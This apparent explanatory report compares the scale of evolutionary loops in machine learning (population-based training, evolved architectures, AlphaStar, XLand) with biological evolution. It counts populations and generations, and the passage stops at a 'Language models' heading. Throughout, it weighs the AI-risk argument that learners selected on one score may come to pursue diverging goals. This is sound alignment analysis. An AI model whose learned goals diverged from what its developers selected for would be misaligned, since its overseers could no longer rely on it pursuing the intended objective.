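# The scale of evolutionary loops in machine learning compared with biological evolution

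## What is being compared, and why the comparison matters

Evolutionary methods in machine learning keep a population of candidate models, score each one, copy the better ones with small changes, and repeat. Engineers took this scheme from biology and use it to tune the settings of a training run, to find layouts for neural networks (the adjustable numerical functions behind most current AI), and to blend existing models into new ones. Biological evolution is a similar loop that has run for three to four billion years, and it produced animals that learn and have goals of their own. Those goals often differ from reproductive success, which is what evolution selected for. People who worry about advanced AI have put great weight on this difference, so it matters whether any machine loop is large enough, or built in the right way, to produce it again.

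### Selection as a loop

Selection needs an inherited description that can vary. In an animal this is the genome. In a machine it may be a set of hyperparameters (the settings that govern training, such as how much the learner changes after each mistake), a network's architecture, or the proportions in which to mix several finished models. Copying has to introduce some variation, and the variants that do better have to leave more copies. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992) point out that the same logic would apply to self-reproducing robots. They also note that a useless mutation can spread through a population by chance, and that selection cannot act on a change whose effect on reproduction is negligible.

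"Fitness" means different things in biology and in machine learning. An organism's fitness is its success in passing on genes, and biologists usually mean *inclusive* fitness, which also counts the reproduction of relatives who carry the same genes. Nobody assigns this fitness; it is the result of which organisms reproduce. In a machine loop, a programmer defines in advance how candidates are scored, and the loop uses the scores to select which ones to copy.

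Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, ran a loop with all the parts. Their population held 1,000 image-labelling networks, each with its layout stored in a graph called its DNA. A worker computer picked two networks at random and deleted the less accurate one. It then copied the other, made a random change to the copy (such as inserting a layer), trained the copy on labelled pictures and added it to the population. Fitness was accuracy on pictures kept out of the training set.

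### Learning inside selection

The step "trained the copy" is itself a loop, normally gradient descent. The computer measures the network's error, works out which small change to each weight (each adjustable number in the network) would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The outer loop scores whole models and decides which to copy, with changes, into the next round. The inner loop is the learning that one model does between two steps of the outer loop.

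Animals have the same two levels. The outer loop is natural selection, which acts on genomes over many lifetimes, and the inner loop is the learning a brain does in one lifetime. A genome cannot list the right action for every situation an animal will meet, so it supplies likes, dislikes and drives, and the animal learns how to act on them. An evolved goal, in this report, is a reward, drive or preference that selection built into a learner and that the learner pursues.

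The two levels need not optimize for the same thing. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) describe their method as a "two-timescale learning system" and state that the score used for selection can differ from the function that gradient descent improves, though the two should be correlated. They treat this as a convenience, since an engineer can, for instance, select translation models directly on a standard measure of translation quality while training them on something easier to differentiate. The same separation could also allow a learner's goals to come to differ from fitness.

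In this report, "outer loop" always means selection among whole individuals or models. The AI literature sometimes uses "outer" and "inner" one level down. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) takes a program that learns to play Pac-Man and calls the learning algorithm "outer" and the trained player "inner". In that usage, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, and some writers hold that this is the proper comparison.

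### What there is to count

Population size is the number of individuals or candidates alive, or under comparison, at one time. The evaluation budget is the number of candidates scored in a whole run, together with the computation used to score them. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP here is an amount, not a speed. For each network in a run, Real and colleagues estimated the FLOP needed to process one batch of images and multiplied it by the number of batches processed in training and testing. They then added up the results for all the networks. The average run came to about 9×10^19 FLOP. They offered this as a coarse figure because it leaves out work such as loading data and copying memory.

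A generation is one step from parent to offspring. This definition is clear in a loop that replaces its whole population at once. Many machine loops instead replace models one at a time, so that computers assigned quick-to-train models don't sit idle until the slowest has finished. In those loops, "generation" can mean several things.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a loop that kept a population of 100 networks. In each cycle, the program drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate of them with one change, trained and scored the copy, and discarded the oldest network in the population. A run ended once the program had scored 20,000 networks, including the initial 100. The run had 19,900 generations if each cycle counts as one, or 199 if a generation is a complete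 turnover of the population.

Neither figure counts steps from parent to offspring. The run used 450 graphics processors for about seven days. Each processor trained one network at a time, at a little under four hours each, and so trained about 44 in succession. The program could not copy a network until it had finished training. At average training times, a line of descent therefore could not run much beyond 44 steps, and about 40 is more likely because networks also had to wait their turn as parents. The same run thus had 19,900 generations by one count and about 40 along a line of descent. The second count is the one to use, because only it is comparable with the biological count.

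### Goals that once served fitness

Tooby and Cosmides gave the standard account of how evolved goals relate to fitness. They wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection on an organism's ancestors produced mechanisms that, together with its present surroundings, cause its behaviour. Their example is a woman salting her eggs. They would ask what salt preference humans inherited, and how it matched their need for salt and their chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, rather than how the salt increases her fitness, which they considered a largely unproductive question. Goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant" are plausible parts of an inherited mind, but "maximize your fitness" is not. They thought it probably impossible to build that goal into any computational system, though they cited biologists who disagreed.

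That last claim is stronger than the argument needs. A reader on the forum LessWrong offered a simpler explanation, that thinking uses energy and can go wrong. A dragonfly's brain is too small to represent fitness. For most of human history, even a person who chose every meal and friendship by reasoning about its effect on their descendants would probably have done worse than one born with some of the right answers.

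The gap between fitness and evolved goals, which from here on is called divergence, comes in three grades.

The mildest case is a *proxy*, where the learner pursues something that correlates with fitness but is not fitness itself. The human taste for sugar is an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the site *Read the Sequences*, describes human taste as an adaptation to a life of apples, roast rabbit and near-starvation. In that life, a liking for sweet things led people to food they needed, so it did no harm that they pursued sweetness rather than fitness. An observer who watched only their behaviour could hardly have told which of the two they were pursuing.

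When the environment changes, a proxy goal can become a *mismatch*, where pursuing it lowers fitness. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) state the general rule that adaptations work now only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the respects their design depends on. Cheap chocolate is a familiar example, though it is unclear how much eating it reduces the number of surviving children people have. Sexual desire is a more direct example. It once led to births fairly reliably, but with contraception people can satisfy it for decades without having children.

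*Informed indifference* goes further, because the learner understands what fitness is and still does not pursue it. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (2022) asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that serves the same fitness purpose better, by calculation. In a more extreme version, they would be killed now and their atoms made into something that spreads their genes as effectively as those atoms can. Almost nobody would accept. These are thought experiments, not data, but there is little doubt about the answers, and they do not come from ignorance of biology. The evidence for this grade comes from a single species and a recent part of its history, since brains have been able to represent natural selection for less than two centuries, as Yudkowsky remarks in *Thou Art Godshatter*.

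### Whether fitness was ever the target

All of this assumes that a goal can diverge from fitness. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, disputes the assumption in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He argues that selection favours particular traits, and that the traits it favours keep changing. Dark peppered moths spread in English cities when factory soot made them harder for birds to see, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria benefit from making a toxin and its antidote while their rivals have no defence. Once every survivor is immune, they benefit from dropping the toxin and then the antidote, until making the toxin is an advantage again.

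Sotala illustrates what fitness measures with a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder mates all of the 36, three quarters of the 48 and half of the 16, which raises the light variant from 60% of the gene pool to 67.5%. If each chosen moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, the light variant has a fitness of 45, meaning 45 copies in the next generation for each copy in this one, and the dark variant has a fitness of 32.5. Sotala says it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimising for fitness. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures measure how strongly the breeding favoured them. An older paper on the logic of evolutionary theory, *Concepts of fitness and selection*, supports this reading. It examines four definitions of fitness and finds that under each one,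 fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

He also thinks contraception is a poor example. Desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because infants die without care. Foraging peoples have also long limited their families by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended that way. People have always weighed children against other things they want, and most still want children. On this view, humans kept the goals that selection gave them, and an AI trained on one constant criterion should keep its goal even more reliably.

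The commenter who replied most fully to the post accepted most of these facts but denied that they are reassuring. Wild moths turned dark because dark moths survived and reproduced. A breeder picks a colour and arranges reproduction to produce it, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which moths reproduce, and the colour follows. The warning from evolution requires only that drives which once led to descendants persist after their consequences have changed, not that evolution has a fixed target, and falling birth rates suggest that this has happened. Sotala answered that he accepts this weaker claim but rejects the stronger one, that the human record gives reason to expect behaviour to diverge unrecognisably from the original objective.

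So the analogy survives, though the size of the expected divergence remains open. Sotala's breeder is also useful because a machine loop works like one, in that somebody chose the score and it usually stays the same throughout. Even if the target of natural selection is in doubt, one can look up the target of a machine loop and compare it with what the learner pursues.

### From the warning to a test

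Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as a warning about AI training. In passages Sotala quotes in the same exchange, Yudkowsky argues that hard training on an exact objective does not put that objective inside the resulting mind. Soares argues that once humans could reason about fitness, they invented condoms instead of pursuing it. Critics answer that ordinary AI training has no outer loop comparable to natural selection. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that what each generation of animals learns is lost when it dies. Byrnes stresses that engineers, not an automated search, design the learning algorithms.

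Some machine learning does have an outer loop, however, so it is the obvious place to look. Population-based training (Jaderberg and colleagues) trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces a weak one with a copy of a stronger one, including its weights, then alters the copy's hyperparameters. Architecture evolution, as in the two image-classifier loops above, mutates a network's layout, trains the result and breeds from the most accurate networks. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) introduced evolved model merging, which searches for good ways to combine the weights and layers of finished models. It scores each combination without training it, so it has an outer loop but no inner one.

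The question is whether any of these loops, or the larger ones that came later, is strong enough to produce a learner whose goals differ from the score used to select it, and, if so, which grade of difference it can produce. A proxy requires an outer loop that can change what its learners find rewarding. A mismatch also requires the learner's surroundings to change after selection. Informed indifference also requires a learner that can understand the score, which no image classifier can do.

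## Population sizes and generation counts in biological evolution

Biologists measure a population's size either by head count or by *effective population size*, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of random drift as the real one. Drift is the part of genetic change that comes from chance, as when a healthy animal drowns or a parent happens to pass on one copy of a gene rather than the other. The effective size is usually far smaller than the head count, and it is mostly the better guide to how well selection can work.

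### Head count and effective size

*Generation Length* (Allendorf and Ryman, 2026) traces the idea of effective population size, written Ne, to a 1931 paper by the geneticist Sewall Wright. Suppose that N animals each carry two copies of every gene and all have the same chance of becoming parents. Two copies picked from the next generation then have a 1-in-2N chance of descending from the same parental copy. So heterozygosity, the chance that two randomly picked copies differ, falls by a fraction 1/(2N) every generation. Real populations lose heterozygosity faster, because their numbers rise and fall, one sex may outnumber the other, and some animals leave far more young than others. Ne is the value of N at which the formula gives a population's actual rate of loss.

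The effective population size can be much smaller than the number of breeding animals. In a herd of 10 breeding males and 90 breeding females, half of the next generation's genes come through the 10 males, and Wright's formula gives an effective size of 4 × 10 × 90 / 100, or 36. Temporary drops in population can reduce it even more. Over several generations, the effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation, so nine generations of 10,000 animals and one of 100 give an effective size of about 900.

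How well selection works depends on effective population size (Ne), because selection competes with genetic drift. Selection tends to make a slightly helpful variant more common each generation, while drift changes its frequency at random, by larger amounts in smaller populations. The smaller Ne is, the larger an advantage must be for selection to outweigh drift. The total number of individuals still affects the supply of new variants, since every birth is another chance for a useful mutation.

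The genetic diversity of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* implies an effective population size of about a million, far below the number of living flies. But Karasov, Messer and Petrov (2010), in *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation at Single Sites*, found that resistance to common insecticides had evolved several times within single populations in the few decades since spraying began. In a population of a million, any particular one-letter mutation should arise only once in several hundred generations, and most new mutations disappear by chance even when they help. They therefore concluded that the effective size for recent adaptation is at least 100 times the usual figure. The usual figure is lower because diversity still reflects rare population crashes in the distant past, whereas recent adaptation depends on the number of flies alive at the time.

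Genetic drift acts once per generation, so its total effect depends on the number of generations as well as the population size. For populations in which parents of different ages breed at the same time, Allendorf and Ryman define generation length as the average age of parents when their offspring are born, weighting mothers and fathers equally. For humans they give 23.2 years for mothers and 30.7 for fathers, a mean of 27. They also describe a model of Swedish moose in which 100 adults survive each hunting season. Sparing the calves gave a larger effective population size than shooting only calves, because more animals bred. But it also made the breeders younger and the generations shorter, so the herd lost diversity nearly twice as fast per year.

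### The human line

Textbooks usually put the human effective population size (Ne) near 10,000, and one person's genome is enough to check this. A person's two copies of a stretch of DNA trace back to a shared ancestor 2Ne generations ago on average. Both lines of descent accumulate mutations at a rate μ per letter per generation, so the copies should differ at a fraction 4Neμ of their letters. *Inference of human population history from individual whole-genome sequences* (Li and Durbin, 2011) lists a Yoruba man whose two copies differ at about 1.01 letters per thousand. The paper assumes a mutation rate of 2.5 per 100 million letters per generation, which gives an Ne of about 10,100. Li and Durbin note that the true rate may be lower, and halving it would double the estimate, so the textbook figure is good to within a factor of two or so.

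Effective population size is also an average over a long past. Li and Durbin's method recovers some of the changes in size from how the differences between a person's two copies of the genome cluster. A stretch with few differences has a recent shared ancestor, and if unusually many stretches have shared ancestors from the same period, the population was small then. They infer that the European and East Asian populations peaked at about 13,500 around 150,000 years ago and fell to 1,200 between 40,000 and 20,000 years ago. The Yoruba genomes show a milder dip, from 16,100 to 5,700, with a partial recovery by 20,000 years ago.

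Effective population sizes were larger further back. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates an average of 198,000 for the common ancestors of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. The estimate is based on the finding that in about 40% of the ape genome outside the sex chromosomes, the family tree of the DNA differs from that of the species. This happens more in large populations, because separate gene lineages last longer and are more likely to still exist when a species splits. An earlier paper, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, assumed a single drop from 100,000 to 10,000 and found that a date of about a million years ago fit best.

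Estimates of the number of generations since the human and chimpanzee lines split range from about 200,000 to 350,000. Yoo and colleagues date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Allendorf and Ryman prefer an estimate of 7 to 8 million, which is based on measured ages of chimpanzee and gorilla parents and agrees better with the fossils. Dividing 5.5 million years by the human generation length of 27 years gives about 200,000 generations, and dividing 8 million by the chimpanzee length of just under 25 years gives about 325,000. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* used 350,000 generations in its simulations, based on 7 million years at 20 years per generation.

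### The disputed bottleneck

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. That period spans nearly 4,900 generations at the 24 years per generation they assumed. Their program, FitCoal, uses the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many gene variants appear in one sampled genome copy, how many in two, and so on.

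*A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya* (Deng, Nielsen and Song, 2024) argues that the crash is probably an artefact of the program, FitCoal. Hu and colleagues detected the signal only in African populations, although African and non-African populations separated less than 100,000 years ago and must share any earlier crash. Very different population histories can also produce almost the same spectrum. Deng and colleagues used another program, mushi, to find a history with only a mild decline whose spectrum nearly matched the one the crash would leave. They simulated genomes under this mild history and ran three programs on them. Two recovered roughly the mild history, but FitCoal reported a sharp, severe bottleneck. *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than a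 model without it.

The original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), checking both programs against ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of the spectrum's 215 categories, while mushi's estimates were off by about two orders of magnitude. FitCoal also recovered a bottleneck from data simulated with one, which mushi failed to do. The team now reports no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

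The last result would remove one of the objections. The rest of the reply is less convincing. Deng and colleagues used mushi only to construct a population history without a crash, and FitCoal then falsely detected one. Mushi's inaccuracy matters only if it distorted the spectrum they gave to FitCoal, and FitCoal's ability to detect real bottlenecks does not rule out false detections. The FitCoal team also cites a gap in the African fossil record and the fusion of two chromosomes that left humans with 46, compared with 48 in chimpanzees and gorillas. But fossil gaps can have other causes, and the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* places the fusion only "probably" near that time.

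All the models in this debate treat our ancestors as one well-mixed population, which may be wrong. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* fits the genomes much better with two populations that split about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 290,000 years ago, contributing 79% and 21% of present-day ancestry. In *Effects of Social Structure on Effective Population Size Change Estimates*, Parreira (2025) warns that an apparent change in effective size may reflect such structure, or migration, and that effective size has a complex relation to the number of individuals alive. Nobody can therefore say how many people an effective size of 10,000 represents.

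Whether the bottleneck was real matters little for a comparison with machine loops. It would have weakened selection for about 2% of the generations since the chimpanzee split, and the drives that people share with other apes evolved long before it.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists infer the human figures from DNA, but in the best-measured case they counted generations as evolution happened. Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in February 1988, six from each of two strains that differ only by a harmless marker. Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes the routine. Every day someone moves 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, where the cells multiply until they run out of glucose. Growing back a hundredfold takes about 6.7 doublings, so a day is about 6.7 generations. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski,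 2015) explains that the laboratory freezes samples every 75 days, or 500 generations, and can later revive them.

The populations had reached 73,500 generations when the pandemic forced the laboratory to freeze them in 2020, according to *The stagnation paradox*. The experiment has since resumed, and at about 2,400 generations a year it should now be past 80,000. That is a substantial fraction of the generations since the chimpanzee split, in much larger populations. Each flask ends the day with roughly 500 million cells, of which about 5 million start the next day's growth. Over the roughly 11,000 days before the freeze, the twelve populations produced about 7×10^13 cells in total.

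To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with their ancestors in one flask and see which increases more in a day. *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli* reports that by generation 20,000 the evolved bacteria were about 70% fitter on this test, and that four of the twelve populations had acquired faulty DNA repair, which made them mutate much faster. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that the bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations, even though the experimenters had kept their surroundings as constant as they could.

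The gain is relative to a rival. Selection improved the traits that the daily competition rewarded. *The stagnation paradox* points out that evolved populations grown on their own yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor did, although readers often take the gain to mean faster growth in general.

After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations also evolved the ability to eat citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally cannot do. The other eleven did not, though their medium also contained citrate, as a buffer, and they had similar numbers of cells. Large populations and many generations therefore do not guarantee that a particular innovation will appear, even a useful one that needs only a few mutations. The bacteria also reproduce asexually, so two useful mutations that arise in different cells cannot combine in one descendant. Most of the machine loops described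 so far share this limit because they copy one parent at a time.

The experiment shows how a simple organism can evolve over tens of thousands of generations in a simple environment. Bacteria adapt almost entirely through the outer loop. The bacteria in the flasks did not evolve goals in the sense that matters here, because they were not learners, and the experiment's 10^13 cells should not be counted as trials of anything like a brain.

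### One line of descent and all of life

The largest figure for biological evolution is the total number of cells that have ever lived. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (Crockford et al., 2023) estimates this total at 10^39 to 10^40, based on a reconstruction of how much carbon living things have taken up since life began. About 10^30 cells are alive today. If that was typical of the past, the total corresponds to between one and ten billion successive turnovers of the population, so the number of cells alive at once contributes more to the total than the number of turnovers.

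Selection builds complicated traits by adding changes to earlier ones along a line of descent, and within a species the population's size determines how many variants selection can act on at each step. A useful mutation in a seabed microbe does nothing for the ancestors of monkeys unless it enters their genomes, which rarely happens between such distant relatives. Lives in separate lineages therefore do not add up to one long search. The total number of lives across the planet is useful for estimating how many attempts it took before a line of clever animals evolved anywhere. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses a total of this kind, expressed as computation, as one of its anchors for estimating what it would take to train a transformative AI.

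The relevant length for the origin of human goals is that of our own lineage, which depends on where we start counting. The split from chimpanzees is too late a starting point for most drives, because chimpanzees also get hungry, take fright and pull their hands away from fire. Even fish seek food when they are short of it, flee from predators and learn to avoid places where they have been hurt. Fish need not feel anything to have such goals, since an evolved goal only has to steer the learner. Some of these similarities may have evolved independently, but common descent is the simpler explanation for most of them, and it puts the starting point at the early vertebrates, more than 500 million years ago.

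No one has measured the average generation length over 500 million years of evolution. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* counts 1.45 million generations of 20 years each since the human lineage split from macaques 29 million years ago. Earlier ancestors were mostly smaller and bred at a younger age. Allendorf and Ryman give a generation length of about 3 years for a ground squirrel and for the median bird species, and 8 for brown trout. An average of one to five years would give 100 to 500 million generations over the whole period. The image-classifier run with 20,000 networks had about 40 generations along a line of descent.

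That figure is an upper limit on what selection needed. Hunger may have taken its basic form early, with selection mainly maintaining it afterward. Changing an existing drive is also much quicker than building one. Dog breeders turned the hunting drives of wolves into a collie's drive to herd in a few thousand generations at most. A machine learning loop that started from a learner with a working reward system would have far less to do than evolution did.

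The relevant number of generations also depends on the grade of divergence. Selection has acted on proxies such as hunger throughout the long history of vertebrates. A mismatch can arise much faster, as with the contraceptive pill, which has been on sale for only two or three human generations. For informed indifference, in which people understand fitness but don't pursue it, the relevant number is the six or seven generations born since people worked out natural selection. Selection has had almost no opportunity to favour those who understood fitness and then pursued it, so the human case gives almost no evidence about whether the indifference would survive many more generations of selection on minds that understand fitness.

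The last column of the table multiplies population by generations for the two ancestral lines and for the fruit fly. The human and fly entries are minimums because they use effective population size, which is normally smaller than the actual number of individuals. The vertebrate row assumes an effective size between 10,000 and a million, and the fly row assumes ten to fifteen generations a year over the sixty years to 2010.

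| Case | Population | Generations | Individuals tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human line since the chimpanzee split | Effective size about 10,000 in the last million years, perhaps 200,000 near the split | 200,000 to 350,000 | At least 2×10^9 |
| Vertebrate line leading to humans | Unknown; 10^4 to 10^6 assumed | 100 to 500 million | 10^12 to 5×10^14 |
| Fruit fly since modern insecticides | Effective size at least 10^8 | 600 to 900 | At least 6×10^10 |
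| *E. coli* experiment up to 2020 | 12 populations, each between 5 and 500 million cells | 73,500 | About 7×10^13 |
| All cells that have ever lived | About 10^30 alive today | 10^9 to 10^10 on average | 10^39 to 10^40 |

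## Population-based training

Evolutionary loops in machine learning are far smaller than those in biology. Population-based training, which researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, usually keeps between 8 and 80 models and goes through a few hundred rounds of selection at most. It searches for good hyperparameters, the settings that affect how well a neural network trains. Engineers already had two main ways to find them. In random search, they trained many networks side by side with random settings and kept the best, which wasted most of the computing on bad settings. In hand-tuning, they ran one training after another and adjusted the settings each time, which could take months. Jaderberg and colleagues describe their method as a hybrid of the two. It trains many networks side by side but drops bad settings along the way, so the search takes no longer than a single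 training run.

### How a round works

Each member of the population, called a worker, holds one model's weights and hyperparameters. In Jaderberg and colleagues' method, every worker repeats five operations until training ends.

1. *Step* updates the weights once by gradient descent, using the worker's current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval* scores the model. For game-playing agents, the score was the average reward over the last 10 episodes of play. For translation it was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones.
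3. *Ready* checks whether the worker has trained long enough since its last turn for a comparison to mean anything.
4. *Exploit* compares the worker with the others. In one version, a worker in the bottom fifth discards its weights and hyperparameters and takes those of a random worker in the top fifth. In another, the program picks one rival at random and copies it only if its score is higher by a statistically significant margin.
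5. *Explore* alters the hyperparameters of a worker that has just copied another, usually by multiplying each of them by 0.8 or 1.2 at random. For image generators the factors were 0.5 and 2.

Training then resumes from the copied weights. The workers read each other's scores from shared storage and run at their own pace.

A toy example in the same paper shows why copying helps. Two workers try to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9. Gradient descent cannot use this formula, so it follows a stand-in, 1.2 − (ax² + by²), where a and b are hyperparameters. One worker has a = 1 and b = 0, so it can improve only x, and the other has a = 0 and b = 1, so it can improve only y. Without copying, each worker's score stays below about 0.4, because the coordinate it cannot change subtracts 0.81. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps and slightly alters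 the direction of its updates, the pair reaches the true maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying, with a little from the alterations.

The program varied very few hyperparameters. For the strategy game StarCraft II, it changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For translation, it changed the learning rate and three dropout rates, which set how much of the network to switch off at random during training.

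Copying trained weights has no close counterpart in animals. Because of it, a generation in population-based training is a short part of one long training run rather than a lifetime. Much of the method's benefit comes from copying the weights. In a test on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments, selection on hyperparameters alone did worse than the full method on all four levels and worse than random search on three. Selection on weights alone did worse than the full method on three levels.

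Nearly all the settings that these loops varied affect how a model learns, not what it is rewarded for. The exception is in the Atari experiments, which trained Feudal Networks. In these agents, one part of the network sets goals and another part earns an internal reward for pursuing them. The weight on that internal reward was one of the three hyperparameters under selection. So selection could already change what an agent was rewarded for in 2017, though only by adjusting one number in a reward that engineers had designed. Selection went further in DeepMind's later Capture the Flag agents, whose internal rewards evolved.

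### Forty generations

Jaderberg and colleagues used 40 workers on each DeepMind Lab level, 80 on each of four Atari games, 30 on each of six small StarCraft II tasks, 32 for English-to-German translation and 45 for image generation. Population-based training beat random search with the same number of workers in all three sets of games. On Atari, the best agent's average score rose from 147% to 181% of human performance. In translation, where the baseline was a schedule that experts had tuned heavily, BLEU rose only from 22.30 to 22.65.

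The number of rounds depends on the length of training and the interval between selection points. Translation models trained for 400,000 steps with selection every 2,000, and image generators trained for 1,000,000 steps with selection every 5,000, so both had at most 200 rounds. The Atari agents trained for 250 million steps each, and the interval in the game experiments was between 1 and 10 million steps, so they had between 25 and 250 rounds.

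Most workers in a round just continue training, so a round is not equivalent to a generation. In the main image-generation runs, only the bottom fifth, or about 9 of the 45 workers, copied another worker. A line of descent therefore passed through a copy about once every five rounds, or roughly 40 times in all, about the same as in the architecture search with 20,000 networks. The image-generation loop scored models about 9,000 times and made about 1,800 copies. Even the number of copies overstates the amount of useful selection, because the hyperparameters and scores hardly changed in the second half of training.

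Jaderberg and colleagues also traced the family tree of this population and found that all the final workers descended from a single initial one. They attributed this to the method's greediness, meaning that it always favours whichever model is currently ahead. But random copying could produce a similar result. If a program overwrote random workers with copies of other random workers, a population of 45 would trace back to one ancestor after about 2,000 copies on average. A shared ancestor is therefore weak evidence of strong selection in a population this small.

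### Why nobody built a larger population

The 2017 paper includes a direct test of population size on Atari. The scores below are for the best worker at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Workers | Amidar | Gravitar | Ms. Pac-Man | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,511 | 4,110 | 5,509 | 1,958 |
| 20 | 2,454 | 4,202 | 5,714 | 2,213 |
| 40 | 2,752 | 4,481 | 8,124 | 2,228 |
| 80 | 3,018 | 5,386 | 9,001 | 2,292 |

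With 10 workers, the method scored below random search on two of the four games. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that populations of 10 or fewer tend to get stuck, that 20 to 40 are enough for consistent gains, and that returns then diminish. The table broadly supports these conclusions. Averaged over the four games, the first doubling raised scores by 20%, the second by 15% and the third by 11%. But scores still rose from 40 to 80 workers, and Gravitar improved most in that last doubling.

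Doubling the population also doubles the computation, and an engineer usually wants one good model at the end. The search space is also small. The learning rates on DeepMind Lab started within a range that spanned a factor of 500, which 28 multiplications by 0.8 are enough to cross. A few dozen workers can cover a space of one to four such hyperparameters, and a few dozen generations can move the values anywhere in it. A population of a million would find almost nothing more unless the inherited description of each model also became much richer.

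Adding more workers also does not fix the method's main weakness, its greedy preference for immediate improvement. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, demonstrated the problem with 50 workers learning to label photographs. The best results come from keeping the learning rate high for much of training and lowering it late. But lowering it at any time immediately raises accuracy, so workers that lower it early win the next comparison and spread their settings through the population. New networks trained with the resulting schedules reached 71.7% accuracy, against 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. Natural selection has the same limitation, since it favours whatever helps reproduction now.

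Dalibard and Jaderberg fixed this by changing the fitness score. They split the workers into groups and scored some of the groups by how fast their networks improved when training continued with another group's settings. This raised accuracy to 76.5% with 50 workers. Accuracy was 76.4% with 36 workers and 76.0% with 22, so more than doubling the population added half a percentage point. In the same paper, they also trained agents to control simulated bodies, again with 50 workers. Training ran for 6 billion steps, with selection every 60 million steps, for a total of 100 rounds. One such experiment used about 160,000 processor-days on ordinary chips, plus time on specialised ones.

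### AlphaStar and XLand

DeepMind's best-known population is probably the league behind AlphaStar, the program that reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained 12 agents at once for 44 days (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races. The other nine were "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The program periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new opponent, and by the end it had created almost 900 of these players, or about 75 for each learning agent.

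*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaStar among the successes of population-based training. This uses the term loosely, because the league had no step in which a weak agent copied a strong one's weights and altered the hyperparameters. The main agents trained without interruption. When an exploiter had done its job, the program reset it to the network trained on human games, either always or with a 25% chance, depending on its type. The reset discarded what the exploiter had learned since. The main agents trained against the frozen players but did not inherit weights from them. The 900 players are therefore not 900 individuals in an evolving population, and the league adds nothing to the count of generations.

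The XLand agents went through population-based training. XLand is a simulated 3D world in which a program generates a huge variety of small games, such as hide and seek or keeping a ball off a particular floor. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes five successive populations. For its first 4 billion steps, each population after the first learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous population. The paper calls these populations generations, but the imitation is closer to teaching than to inheritance, because each new agent started with fresh weights.

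Selection took place within each population. After the first 500 million steps, the program checked every 100 million steps whether one agent was at least as good as another on all three of its measures and more than 1% better overall. If so, it replaced the weaker agent in the pair with the largest gap. The paper's test of the method used 8 agents and 20 billion steps, which allows at most 195 replacements, one per check, or an average of about 24 per agent.

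The settings that could vary were more interesting than in 2017. Besides the learning rate and one other training setting, they included five thresholds that determined which games were too easy or too hard for an agent to practise on. Selection could therefore change an agent's surroundings but not its reward, which the designers changed between populations. The first two populations earned reward for achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged exploration, and the later ones earned the ordinary game reward. The outer loop made a moderate difference. Replacing it with 8 agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's performance by about 20%, while removing the machinery that picked suitable games lowered it by about 65%.

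### Language models

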